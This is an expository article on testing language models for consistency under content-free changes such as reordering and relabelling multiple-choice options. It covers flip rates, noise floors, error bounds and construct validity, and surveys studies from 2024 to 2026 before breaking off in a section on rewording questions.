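# Consistency under meaningless changes as a test of reliable reasoning in language models

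## The test and the argument behind it

In a consistency test, researchers ask a language model the same question several times and change only details that don't affect the correct answer, such as the order of the options, the letters beside them, or the names of the people in a story. If the model's answers change, many researchers conclude that it does not reason reliably, and some conclude that it does not reason at all. Older fields use similar tests. When nobody knows a program's correct output, software engineers use metamorphic testing, in which they run the program on related inputs and compare the results. Psychologists give people two equivalent forms of an exam and check whether the scores agree.

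The following example question has four options. Omar is taller than Lena, Lena is taller than Paul, and Ruth is taller than Omar. Who is the second tallest? The table gives the question in two orders and with two sets of labels.

| Version | Options as the model sees them | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Lena, B. Omar, C. Ruth, D. Paul | B |
| 2 | A. Ruth, B. Paul, C. Omar, D. Lena | C |
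| 3 | 1. Lena, 2. Omar, 3. Ruth, 4. Paul | 2 |
| 4 | 1. Ruth, 2. Paul, 3. Omar, 4. Lena | 3 |

The correct answer is Omar every time, so a model should reply B, then C, then 2, then 3. Each option has a label (the mark beside it), a content (its text) and a position (its place in the list). A content-free change does not alter the meaning of the task or anything that determines the right answer. Each resulting form of the question is called a version.

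A flip occurs when the model chooses options with different content in two equivalent versions of a question, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which this happens. Comparing option letters would miscount flips. A model that answers B to both version 1 and version 2 has flipped from Omar to Paul, while a model that answers B and then C has not flipped. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore maps a model's scores back to the content of the options before counting right answers or flips.

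### How a model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in principle produce the same reply. In sampling, it picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

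Testers can determine a model's choice in two ways. They can take whichever of the labels A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, or they can let the model write a reply and extract the choice from it. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), label probabilities made sense for earlier models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. In instruction-tuned models, the two methods can give different answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of such models "heavily" misrepresent what they go on to write and show more bias towards particular options. A flip rate computed from label probabilities may therefore differ from the one a user would see in written replies.

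The model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each token it writes influences the ones that follow, so a model that has just written "Ruth, Omar, Lena, Paul" mostly has to find Omar's letter. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They rotated the options through four orders and counted a flip whenever the content of the chosen answer changed. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason first cut its 20% flip rate by about 7 percentage points and raised its accuracy by about as much. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained more than 6 points of accuracy, but its flip rate stayed near 54%. Both models are old by now, but it still holds for testers that a flip rate depends on how a model answers as well as on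 the model itself.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the test has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The right answer depends only on content, that is, on what the question asks and what the options say.
2. The change leaves that content as it was.
3. A system that answers from content alone will choose the same content in every version.
4. Therefore, if a system chooses different contents in two versions, something other than content influenced at least one of its answers.

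The first two premises are plainly true for the height question, but not always for real exam questions. An option that reads "all of the above" makes no sense if it is moved to the top of the list, and Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with options of this kind in their MMLU sample. Rewording carries a greater risk of changing a question's meaning. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had a model paraphrase mathematical theorems. In one family of 15 paraphrases, they found 7 that no longer meant the same thing, mostly because "if" had become "exactly when". A model that gives different answers to the original and such a paraphrase may be right both times.

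Premise 3 implicitly assumes that the system makes no random choices, which is often false of commercial models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gave MMLU questions to three OpenAI models, then repeated the identical prompt.

| Model | Answer differs on a plain repeat | Answer differs in a new order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
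| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which the researchers could tell the effect of the new order from chance. The noise floor is the amount of variation when the test is repeated without changes, and flips are evidence that order matters only to the extent that they exceed it.

Premise 3 also assumes that content points to a single option. A person who has ruled out Ruth and Paul but cannot decide between Lena and Omar might take whichever name comes first. That person answers Lena in version 1 and Omar in version 2, even though they used the content the same way both times and position only broke the tie. Language models seem to flip in similar circumstances. Across 41 models with public weights, Ok and colleagues found that flips cluster on questions whose two leading options have nearly equal probability. When they compared a question whose answer flipped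 with one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap in probability about 85% of the time. So the "something other than content" in the conclusion may be a strong bias, or it may be a slight one that changed the answer because two options were nearly tied.

### Invariance and equivariance

"The same answer" means different things for different changes. If a tester rewrites "Omar is taller than Lena" as "Lena is shorter than Omar" and leaves the options alone, the reply itself should stay put. That is invariance. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) gives a formal definition: a mapping Φ from prompts to prompts is an invariance mapping if an ideal model π* satisfies

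π*(x) = π*(Φ(x)) for every prompt x,

where "equals" allows for differences that do not matter to the task, so that "Omar" and "It is Omar" count as equal.

Reordering asks for something else, because the right letter must move with its content. The term for this is equivariance: the output changes in step with the input, as *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) defines it. Write σ for the rearrangement that takes version 1 to version 2. It sends Lena from A to D, Omar from B to C, Ruth from C to A and Paul from D to B. If f(x) is the letter the model gives for version x, then equivariance requires

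f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x)),

and here σ(B) = C. A model that answers B whatever happens is perfectly invariant in its letters, and it fails the reordering test as badly as a model can. Translating each letter into its content turns the requirement back into plain invariance, which is why a single definition of a flip, by content, serves for both kinds of change.

### Finding errors without an answer key

A consistency test can reveal an error even when the tester doesn't know the right answer, which an ordinary accuracy test cannot do. If a model gives different answers to two equivalent versions of a question, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built on this fact in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, which concerns systems whose judgements people cannot grade. In their general scheme, a relation among the inputs guarantees some relation among the true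 answers, and the tester looks for outputs that break it. In the simplest case, invariance, the inputs are equivalent, so the answers should be the same.

The share of questions that flip sets a minimum for the average error rate. Suppose a tester asks N questions in two versions each, and a share F of them flip. Each flipped question has at least one wrong answer, so at least F × N of the 2N answers are wrong, and the average error rate is at least F/2. If 12% of the questions flip, the model is wrong at least 6% of the time, averaged over both versions. The minimum does not apply to either version alone, because all of those errors may fall in the other.

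For questions with only two possible answers, the relation is exact. A lemma in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), a paper on combining classifiers, implies that the average error of two classifiers equals half their disagreement rate plus the share of questions they both get wrong. If the model under version 1 and the model under version 2 are the two classifiers, the bound follows because the share they both get wrong cannot be negative. For instance, if 12% of answers flip and the average error is 10%, the model gets 4% of the questions wrong both times.

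Thomas and Thomas prove a matching result for any number of rewordings. Let p be the share of a theorem's rewordings that the model judges correctly. Then

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the variance of the model's answers, which for true-or-false questions equals half the chance that two rewordings drawn at random get different answers. The second term is never negative, so the error is at least as large as the variance.

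The minimum error rate implied by a flip rate F depends on how flips are counted. If a tester uses K versions of each question and counts a question as flipped when any answer differs, a flipped question guarantees only one wrong answer in K, so the minimum falls from F/2 to F/K. With four orders, a 12% flip rate guarantees an error rate of only 3%. The actual error rate can be much higher. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20% of questions over four orders, which guarantees an error rate of about 5%, but Hanna and Feng, who had the answer key, measured 18%. The difference comes from questions that the model gets wrong the same way every time and from flipped questions with more than one wrong answer.

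The same inequality, rearranged, limits how often an accurate model can flip. Ok and colleagues write it as F ≤ K(1 − A), where A is the accuracy averaged over the orders. At 97% accuracy over four orders, the flip rate cannot exceed 12%. The accuracies in two orders also cannot differ by more than the flip rate, because a question that does not flip is right in both or wrong in both. But equal accuracies do not rule out flips. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) point out in *The ICL Consistency Test* that a model can get the same number of questions right under two prompts without getting the same questions right. If its accuracy is 90% under each prompt, it could flip on anywhere from none to 20% of the questions.

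A changed answer shows that the model makes mistakes, whatever caused the change. Even if the cause is random sampling, at least one of the answers is wrong, and Fluri and colleagues say that a model which often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted where the stakes are high. The noise floor matters only for the claim that order or wording influenced the answer.

### Why a flip does not rule out reasoning

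Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from flips. Weber and colleagues tested eight models from the LLaMA and Alpaca families with 96 combinations of instructions and worked examples. Every factor they varied changed some predictions, and they concluded that the predictions "are not reliable". This is the weak conclusion, that the model is unreliable under the change in question. The strong conclusion, that the model does no genuine reasoning, requires a further premise about what reasoning is. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*: "True reasoning, however, requires invariance". Their own test swaps in new numbers, a structure-preserving change that keeps the method of solution but can change the answer and the difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies the requirement to "robust reasoning",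 which is much easier to defend because reasoning could be real but fragile.

The argument shows that something besides content influenced the answer, but it does not support the strong conclusion that content had no influence. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) models answers as a mixture of memory, reasoning and guessing. Memory gives the right answer when the right option is in the remembered position, and otherwise does no better than chance. Reasoning is assumed to succeed wherever the option is. To use invented percentages, suppose memory produces 30% of the answers, reasoning 50% and guessing 20%. On four-option questions, accuracy is 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20/4, or 85%, when the right option is in its remembered position, and 0.30/4 + 0.50 + 0.20/4, or 62.5%, when it is elsewhere. Accuracy falls by 22.5 points even though the system reasons its way to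 half its answers in both cases, so a fall of that size alone would not show that reasoning was absent.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board does not affect the game. The engine rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 6.1% of the positions, some rotation or reflection changed the rating by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. With eight times as much search, the engine had 3 to 6.6 times fewer failures, but some remained. Although a beginner can spot these errors, it would be odd to infer from them that Leela cannot evaluate chess positions.

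A defender of the strong premise can reply that reasoning, by definition, means applying a rule regardless of a problem's surface details, so a process that depends on those details is not reasoning. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) takes roughly this position. It extends to reasoning the principle of invariance that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out for rational choice, and it treats "genuine reasoner" as a hypothesis that a systematic effect of irrelevant names would refute. But Tversky and Kahneman are best known for showing how regularly people violate the principle, so a strict reading of the definition would disqualify people as well as models. A looser reading that requires only few flips gives up the claim that a flip proves the absence of reasoning and becomes a version of the weak conclusion.

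### Why a pass does not establish reasoning

A rule that picks whichever name comes first in the alphabet chooses Lena in all four versions of the height question. Its answer never flips, but it is always wrong, and the rule never compares heights. Hanna and Feng built a more sensible system that also never flips. A model wrote a free answer without seeing the options, and a fixed text-matching procedure then picked the option closest to it. The order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero by construction, but accuracy fell sharply.

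Memory is the more worrying route, because it can produce right answers. If the height question and the word "Omar" appeared together in the training data, a model could pick Omar under any labels and in any order. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of previously seen token sequences, which typically survives only small changes of surface form. Relabelling the options is a very small change, so a memorised answer could survive it. *None of the Others* (2025) blocks this route by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", so that the model has to reject the remaining options one by one. However, this changes the content of the question. It removes the text a model might remember, but it also creates a different task, in which the correct option is one that is usually wrong in ordinary exams. Either change could cause a fall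 in accuracy.

Labels and order can influence a model even when it passes the test. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* measured how models' internal states moved between versions. Under reordering, 10.1% of the movement was in directions that affect the choice of answer, compared with 2.2% under paraphrases and natural image changes. A model can keep its answer despite this movement if it favoured that answer strongly enough beforehand. A pass also covers only the versions tested. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures in a chess engine when they searched deliberately for positions that would cause them as when they searched at random.

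### Reliability and construct validity

In psychological testing, reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated, and parallel-form reliability is the agreement between two equivalent forms of a test. Thomas and Thomas place their work in that tradition, and content-free versions of a question fit it well. However, researchers tend to blame the model when two versions of a benchmark (a standard question set for comparing models) give different results, whereas people usually suspect the exam when two forms of a school exam do. For example, in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) infer from a changed score that a model "isn't actually very competent".

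Construct validity concerns whether a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Psychologists needed the idea because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. They reviewed 445 benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. When a quality has no agreed definition, they suggest that researchers at least say what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

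By this standard, the flip rate is a good measure of unreliability under reordering, because the flips are themselves the unreliable behaviour. Using it as a measure of reasoning requires much more evidence. It should agree with other tests of reasoning, and it should not merely measure some other quality under a new name. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates are closely tied to accuracy, falling as accuracy rises, so the flip rate would have to be shown to capture something about reasoning that accuracy does not.

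## Renaming and reordering the answer options

Reordering and relabelling the options are the easiest meaningless changes to make, because a short program can apply them to any multiple-choice exam without changing the wording. The program gives each option a fixed identifier, prints the options in a chosen order with chosen labels, and records the model's reply. It then converts the reply back to the identifier, so that it counts an answer as changed only when the model picks an option with different content.

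### Orders, labels and settings

Four options can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. With three sets of labels, such as A to D, 1 to 4 and P to S, each question has 72 versions, so a 1,000-question exam takes 72,000 calls to the model. Ten options can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many to test in full.

Cyclic shifts are the usual shortcut. A single shift moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place. Shift s repeats this move s times, so with K options and places counted from 0, it sends the option in place j to place (j + s) mod K. These are the four shifts of the height question, in which Omar is the right answer.

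| Shift | A | B | C | D | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lena | Omar | Ruth | Paul | B |
| 1 | Paul | Lena | Omar | Ruth | C |
| 2 | Ruth | Paul | Lena | Omar | D |
| 3 | Omar | Ruth | Paul | Lena | A |

Four orderings of the options are enough to put each answer in each position once. Combined with three label sets, they make 12 settings, compared with 72 if all 24 possible orderings were used.

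Testing only the four shifts misses some flips. Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders with eight models on four benchmarks. On average, answers flipped on 37.7% of questions across the four shifts and on 47.2% across all 24 orders. The two measures ranked the results almost identically, so four shifts are enough to compare models, but not to show that a single question is stable. About one in ten questions that were stable under the shifts flipped under another balanced set of four orders. Using only two orders misses many more unstable questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), two random orders revealed 56% of the unstable five-option questions and 48% of the unstable twelve-option ones, while four orders revealed 92% and 82%.

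Cyclic shifts also keep most neighbouring options together. Omar comes right after Lena in three of the four versions above, so the shifts provide little evidence about whether Lena is a more tempting answer when the two names are further apart. A random Latin square, a grid in which every option appears once in each row and each column, keeps the positions balanced and can vary which options are next to each other. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses a random Latin square for each question.

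The tester can use the same four replies per question to compute accuracy in two kinds of setting. A rotation setting applies one shift to the whole exam, so if the right answers were evenly spread over the letters, they stay evenly spread. A placement setting uses, for each question, the shift that puts the right answer at a given letter, so that every right answer is at A, for example. Both are worth computing because they need no extra calls to the model and can give very different accuracy swings.

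### Telling a label habit from a position habit

In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so a model that always picks the letter A and a model that always picks the first option give the same replies under all 24 orders. To tell label bias from position bias, the tester has to vary which letter goes with which position. The table shows what a model with each bias would choose in four versions of the height question.

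| Change from the original | Options as the model sees them | Always picks "A" | Always picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A. Lena, B. Omar, C. Ruth, D. Paul | Lena | Lena |
| New order, labels fixed | A. Paul, B. Lena, C. Omar, D. Ruth | Paul | Paul |
| New labels, order fixed | D. Lena, A. Omar, B. Ruth, C. Paul | Omar | Lena |
| Options move with their labels | D. Paul, A. Lena, B. Omar, C. Ruth | Lena | Paul |

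Reordering the answers while the labels stay in place shows whether a model habitually favors certain options. Changing the labels without reordering the answers then shows whether it favors a label or a position. With four options, combining four shifts of the order with four shifts of the labels gives 16 versions, in which each answer appears exactly once in every combination of label and position.

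Letters out of sequence are unusual, though, which may itself cause a model to make errors. A less disruptive method keeps the order and replaces the whole label set. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with questions from the Ukrainian exam for appellate judges. A tendency to avoid the first slot remained essentially unchanged with digits and Cyrillic letters, so the Latin letter A did not cause it. But 1 comes first in its series, as A does, so this kind of swap cannot distinguish a tendency to avoid the first position from a tendency to avoid whichever label normally comes first.

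### Questions that change when their options move

Options such as "all of the above" and "both A and C" refer to other options. A tester can drop the questions that contain them. Otherwise, the tester has to keep "all of the above" at the bottom while rotating the rest, and rewrite "both A and C" for every order. These options can also create what looks like a position bias. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, such an option was the right answer to 41 questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1 mini scored each option separately without seeing a list, so position could not affect the scores. Its accuracy on questions with the right answer at D was still only 77.4%, and it rose to 82.6% when they removed the questions with these options.

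Options that refer to statements in the question can be safely reordered. LEXam, a benchmark of law exams that Ovcharov also tested, has options like "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question. Roman numerals would be confusing labels for these options. Digits cause a similar problem when the options are numbers. If the third option is 2, a reply of "2" could mean the second option or the third. Duplicate options also need a check, because a model that switches between identical options has not changed its answer. The Ukrainian exam contained four questions that each had two identical options.

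The effect of shuffling is harder to interpret when the options are numbers. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU presents its options in logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guides to exam writing recommend this because a random order can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Shuffling the options keeps the right answer the same but removes an order that helps the reader, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the harder layout. Reversing the list to 3, 2, 1, 0 moves the options but keeps them in numerical order.

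Finally, some labels already mean something. If a tester marks options with "true" and "false" or "positive" and "negative", swapping the labels changes the meaning of the prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) has models classify sentiment on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reverses the scale so that 1 means very positive. If a model has learned to associate high numbers with praise, its mistakes on the reversed scale may come from that association and not from misjudging the sentiment. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tried marking every option with "X" and suspected that even this introduced a bias, because the letter is commonly used for wrong answers.

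### How a swing of 40 points can leave every known answer in place

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly however the options are ordered, and always picks A on the other 40. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, it gets 10 of those 40 by luck and scores 70. It scores 100 if the tester moves every right answer to A, and 60 if the tester moves them all to B. Its accuracy changes by 40 points, even though it gets the same 60 questions right every time.

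A second model knows the same 60 answers and guesses at random on the rest.

| Result | Picks A when it doesn't know | Guesses at random when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Score, right answers spread evenly | 70 | 70 on average |
| Score, all right answers at A | 100 | 70 on average |
| Score, all right answers at B | 60 | 70 on average |
| Questions that flip over four shifts | 40 | about 39 |
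| Right in every version | 60 | about 60 |

The two models know the same amount and flip equally often, but only the first has a swing between placement settings. Ok and colleagues prove the general rule that this swing equals the flip rate multiplied by the accuracy gap among the questions that flip. For the first model, the flip rate is 40% and accuracy on those questions ranges from 0% to 100%, so the swing is 40 points. A large swing therefore means that many answers change and that they tend to become right or wrong together. In rotation settings the first model has no swing, because each shift puts the correct answer at A for ten of the 40 questions it doesn't know, and it scores 70 every time.

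The scores do not show why the model picked A on those 40 questions. A model that could solve all of them but chose by position instead would give the same replies as a model that could solve none. The right-in-every-version rate of 60% fairly describes how much either model reliably gets right, and the random guesser has the same rate.

Averaging a model's accuracy over the four placements of the right answer removes any advantage from favoring a letter. A model that ignores content picks each letter at the same rate wherever the right answer is, so its accuracies with the right answer at A, B, C and D add up to 100% and average 25%. Anything above that comes from content. Ovcharov used this average to study models that saw the options but not the question. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items, and that alone put it above chance, because the exam has more right answers at A than at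 any other letter. GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance after the correction, so it was identifying right answers from the wording of the options alone. A model can therefore choose the same option in every order without using the question.

### Shuffling and relabelling in 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped how researchers interpret these tests. Both used models that are now far out of date, so they are now of interest mainly for their design.

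Gupta and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, with the answer options in their original order and in two random shuffles, keeping the labels fixed. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both in the original order and in a shuffle, then averaged over the two shuffles. Every model scored lower on this measure than its original accuracy, by 6.2% to 27.2% of that accuracy.

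Much of this fall comes from requiring a correct answer in both orders. This requirement can only lower the score, and lucky guesses rarely succeed twice. If a model with accuracy A knows some answers and guesses the rest, with an independent one-in-four chance of being right in each order, its expected fall is (100 − A)/4 points, a quarter of its error rate. The model that knows 60 answers and scores 70 would fall by 7.5 points, to 62.5. The table compares the measured falls with this expectation.

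| Model | Original accuracy | Measured fall, points | Fall expected from guessing, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 13.7 | 12.1 |

In all ten models, guessing would account for about three-quarters of the fall or more. It also explains much of Gemma 7B's seemingly more alarming result on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where it lost 42.9% of its accuracy, falling from 38.9% to 22.2%. A model with that error rate would lose 15.3 of those 16.7 percentage points through guessing. In models like Falcon, the part of the fall that guessing doesn't explain is evidence that reordering did more than reshuffle lucky guesses, but it is much smaller than the total.

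In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made three separate changes to MMLU and to C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They shuffled the options while keeping the labels fixed, replaced the letters with emoji while keeping the options in order, and turned each question into a true/false judgement. Each prompt began with five solved examples, which they relabelled along with the question. They gave every model the same shuffle of each question, so that differences between models could not come from different option orders. The table gives some of their MMLU results.

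| Model | Original | Shuffled | Emoji labels | True/false | Right in the first three | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8% | 44.5% | 38.4% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 82.8% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Platypus2 13B | 57.1% | 55.9% | 52.1% | 60.7% | 37.6% | 29.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 55.7% | 55.1% | 53.0% | 28.3% | 38.1% | 19.1% |

Shuffling lowered each of these models' accuracy by less than two points. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 67.9%, but it answered only 59.9% of the questions correctly in both orders. Gupta and colleagues measured 58.8% for the same model. The set of questions the model got right changed considerably, even though its score stayed nearly the same.

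Relabelling usually lowered accuracy more than shuffling, most of all on C-Eval, where Qwen 7B fell from 59.9% to 24.3% with emoji labels. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped connecting the emoji with the answers. Because this is a failure to use an unfamiliar format, it isn't evidence of whether the model knew the Chinese exam material.

The true/false conversion changes the content of the question. Zhou and colleagues showed the model only the right option and asked whether it was correct, so the right reply was always "correct". A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "correct", or close to zero by almost always answering "incorrect". Vicuna 13B accepted the right option only 28.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which looks more like a bias towards answering "incorrect" than a lack of knowledge. The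 last column of the table includes this bias, so the column before it is the better measure of consistency under relabelling and reordering.

### Taking the labels away

If labels affect a model's answers, a tester can use labels that carry no information. Nowak and colleagues put the same dash in front of every option and asked the model to repeat its chosen option in full. They then used a small language model to turn the reply and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counted the option closest to the reply as the model's choice. On one model, this procedure took about 3% longer than the standard test.

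They compared it with ordinary letters on 13 open models and five benchmarks. Each question was tested with its answer options in their original order and with the right answer moved into each position in turn. The variance of accuracy across these settings fell to about a third of its value with ordinary letters, on a geometric average over models and benchmarks. The next table gives the results for four of the benchmarks. The accuracy columns are averages over the 13 models, calculated from the individual results.

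| Benchmark | Variance with dashes, as a share of variance with letters | Change in accuracy, all settings | Change in accuracy, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.11 | −4.6 points | +0.5 points |
| ARC (school science) | 0.33 | −2.1 points | −0.7 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.49 | −1.0 points | −2.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.99 | −3.6 points | −2.5 points |

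Individual results vary widely around the averages. On CommonsenseQA, a small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy swung by 27.9 points with letters and 2.2 points with dashes. Switching from letters to dashes raised its accuracy in the original order from 42.9% to 52.7% but lowered its average over all settings from 64.2% to 52.3%. GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open model, lost about 9 points on GPQA and 12 on MMLU-Pro, while Gemma 3 12B gained 6 points on MMLU-Pro.

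Some of the lost accuracy had come from models exploiting a pattern in the solved examples. On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers moved the right answers in these examples along with those in the test questions. If every example has its answer at C, a model can score well by choosing C. To show the strength of this effect, they wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and assigned the "right" answers at random. With letters, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% on these meaningless questions, where chance is 25%. With dashes and full-text answers, it still averaged 54%. Testers measuring sensitivity to option order should therefore leave the solved examples unchanged or omit them. On GPQA, where the examples stayed fixed, the new format still reduced the variance for nine of the 13 models.

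When the researchers made the two changes separately, writing out the answer contributed more to the improvement than removing the letters. But matching the written answer to an option introduces errors. Hanna and Feng let models see the options and then matched their free-text answers by similarity of meaning. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini but fell by 15 points for Qwen2.5 7B, and the program could not score many of Qwen's replies. Dashes also don't remove position bias, since some option still has to come first. That may be why MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer positions, showed almost no improvement in variance.

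### How much option order matters in 2026

Option order now makes almost no difference for large models on exams they have nearly mastered. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models that reason before answering 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with the answer options in their original order and in one shuffled order.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Questions that changed between right and wrong |
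|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |

Nearly a third of the smallest model's results changed, but its accuracy barely did, because 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 went from wrong to right. The change in order may not have caused these differences, since when Ku asked the same model each question five times in the same order, it gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of the questions.

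The top three are steady partly because they are accurate. A model that averages 98.75% over two orders cannot flip on more than 2.5% of the questions, so this exam leaves little room for an order effect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study in which Tamba ran every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. How stable a model looks also depends on the exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 22.5% of Hanna and Feng's MMLU questions but on 8.4% of the easier ARC questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell from 20% on MMLU to 6.1% on ARC.

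More recent models may be more affected by option order when they have to reply with a single letter. Ok and colleagues put the answer options of 535 MMLU questions in four orders and measured flip rates of 3.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.2% for GPT-6 Luna. These rates include the noise floor, and the measurements do not show how much of each rate is due to order. Only Luna changed its answers detectably more often in a new order than on a plain repeat. None of the three showed a detectable preference for particular letters.

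Option order still strongly affects decision models, which are fast models that score a list of options in a single pass without writing any text. Companies use them in larger systems, for instance to route a customer's request or to choose an agent's next tool. Liu and colleagues tested ten of them, including OpenAI's Decisions API. On MMLU-Pro, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every tested order was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy.

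The gap widens as the list grows. The Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when it had to be right in every tested order of four options, but only 44.2% with 151 options. Part of that decline comes from the measure, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be right in all 4 orders on 96% of questions, but in all 151 orders on only 22%. Longer lists also produce more near-ties between options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which looked at similar models, found that reordering mostly changed which of its few top-ranked options a model chose. As the number of options grew from 2 to 20, the share of questions on which the model was uncertain rose from 7% to 24%.

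These errors accumulate in a system that acts in several steps. When a model had to succeed in every order of the options on web tasks, the most robust one that Liu and colleagues tested kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. They also tested a design in which the model reads each option as a separate branch after the question, so no option comes before another and the order cannot affect the choice. Adding this design to an existing model without retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, while a model trained with it from the start lost no accuracy.

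## Rewriting the problem without changing what it asks

Testers can rewrite the question itself, as well as shuffle or relabel its answer options. This lets them test problems that have no answer options, such as calculations and plans. A rewrite can easily change the meaning, so they have to check each version before drawing conclusions from a changed answer.

### From new names to new numbers

The table applies five changes to the height question, from the safest to the riskiest.

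| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Ivan is taller than Mei, Mei is taller than Tom, and Aisha is taller than Ivan. | A name brings in facts about a real person, or a pronoun no longer fits. |
| Other notation | O > L, L > P, R > O, where ">" means "is taller than". | The symbol usually means something else. |
| Reordered premises | Ruth is taller than Omar, Omar is taller than Lena, and Lena is taller than Paul. | Words like "he" or "then" now refer to something else. |
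| Paraphrase | Lena is shorter than Omar, Paul is shorter than Lena, and Omar is shorter than Ruth. | The new wording is slightly stronger or weaker. |
| Irrelevant text | The original, plus "Paul has a red bicycle." | The addition affects the answer, or seems to. |

All five changes, if done well, are content-free, because the same person is still the second tallest. But they can make the question easier or harder. The reordered premises in the table let a reader take the ranking straight from the text, whereas the original order mentions the tallest person last. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which reordering the premises of deductive problems cut accuracy by more than 30%. That drop shows that the models were unreliable, but some orders may be harder for any reasoner,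 including a person.

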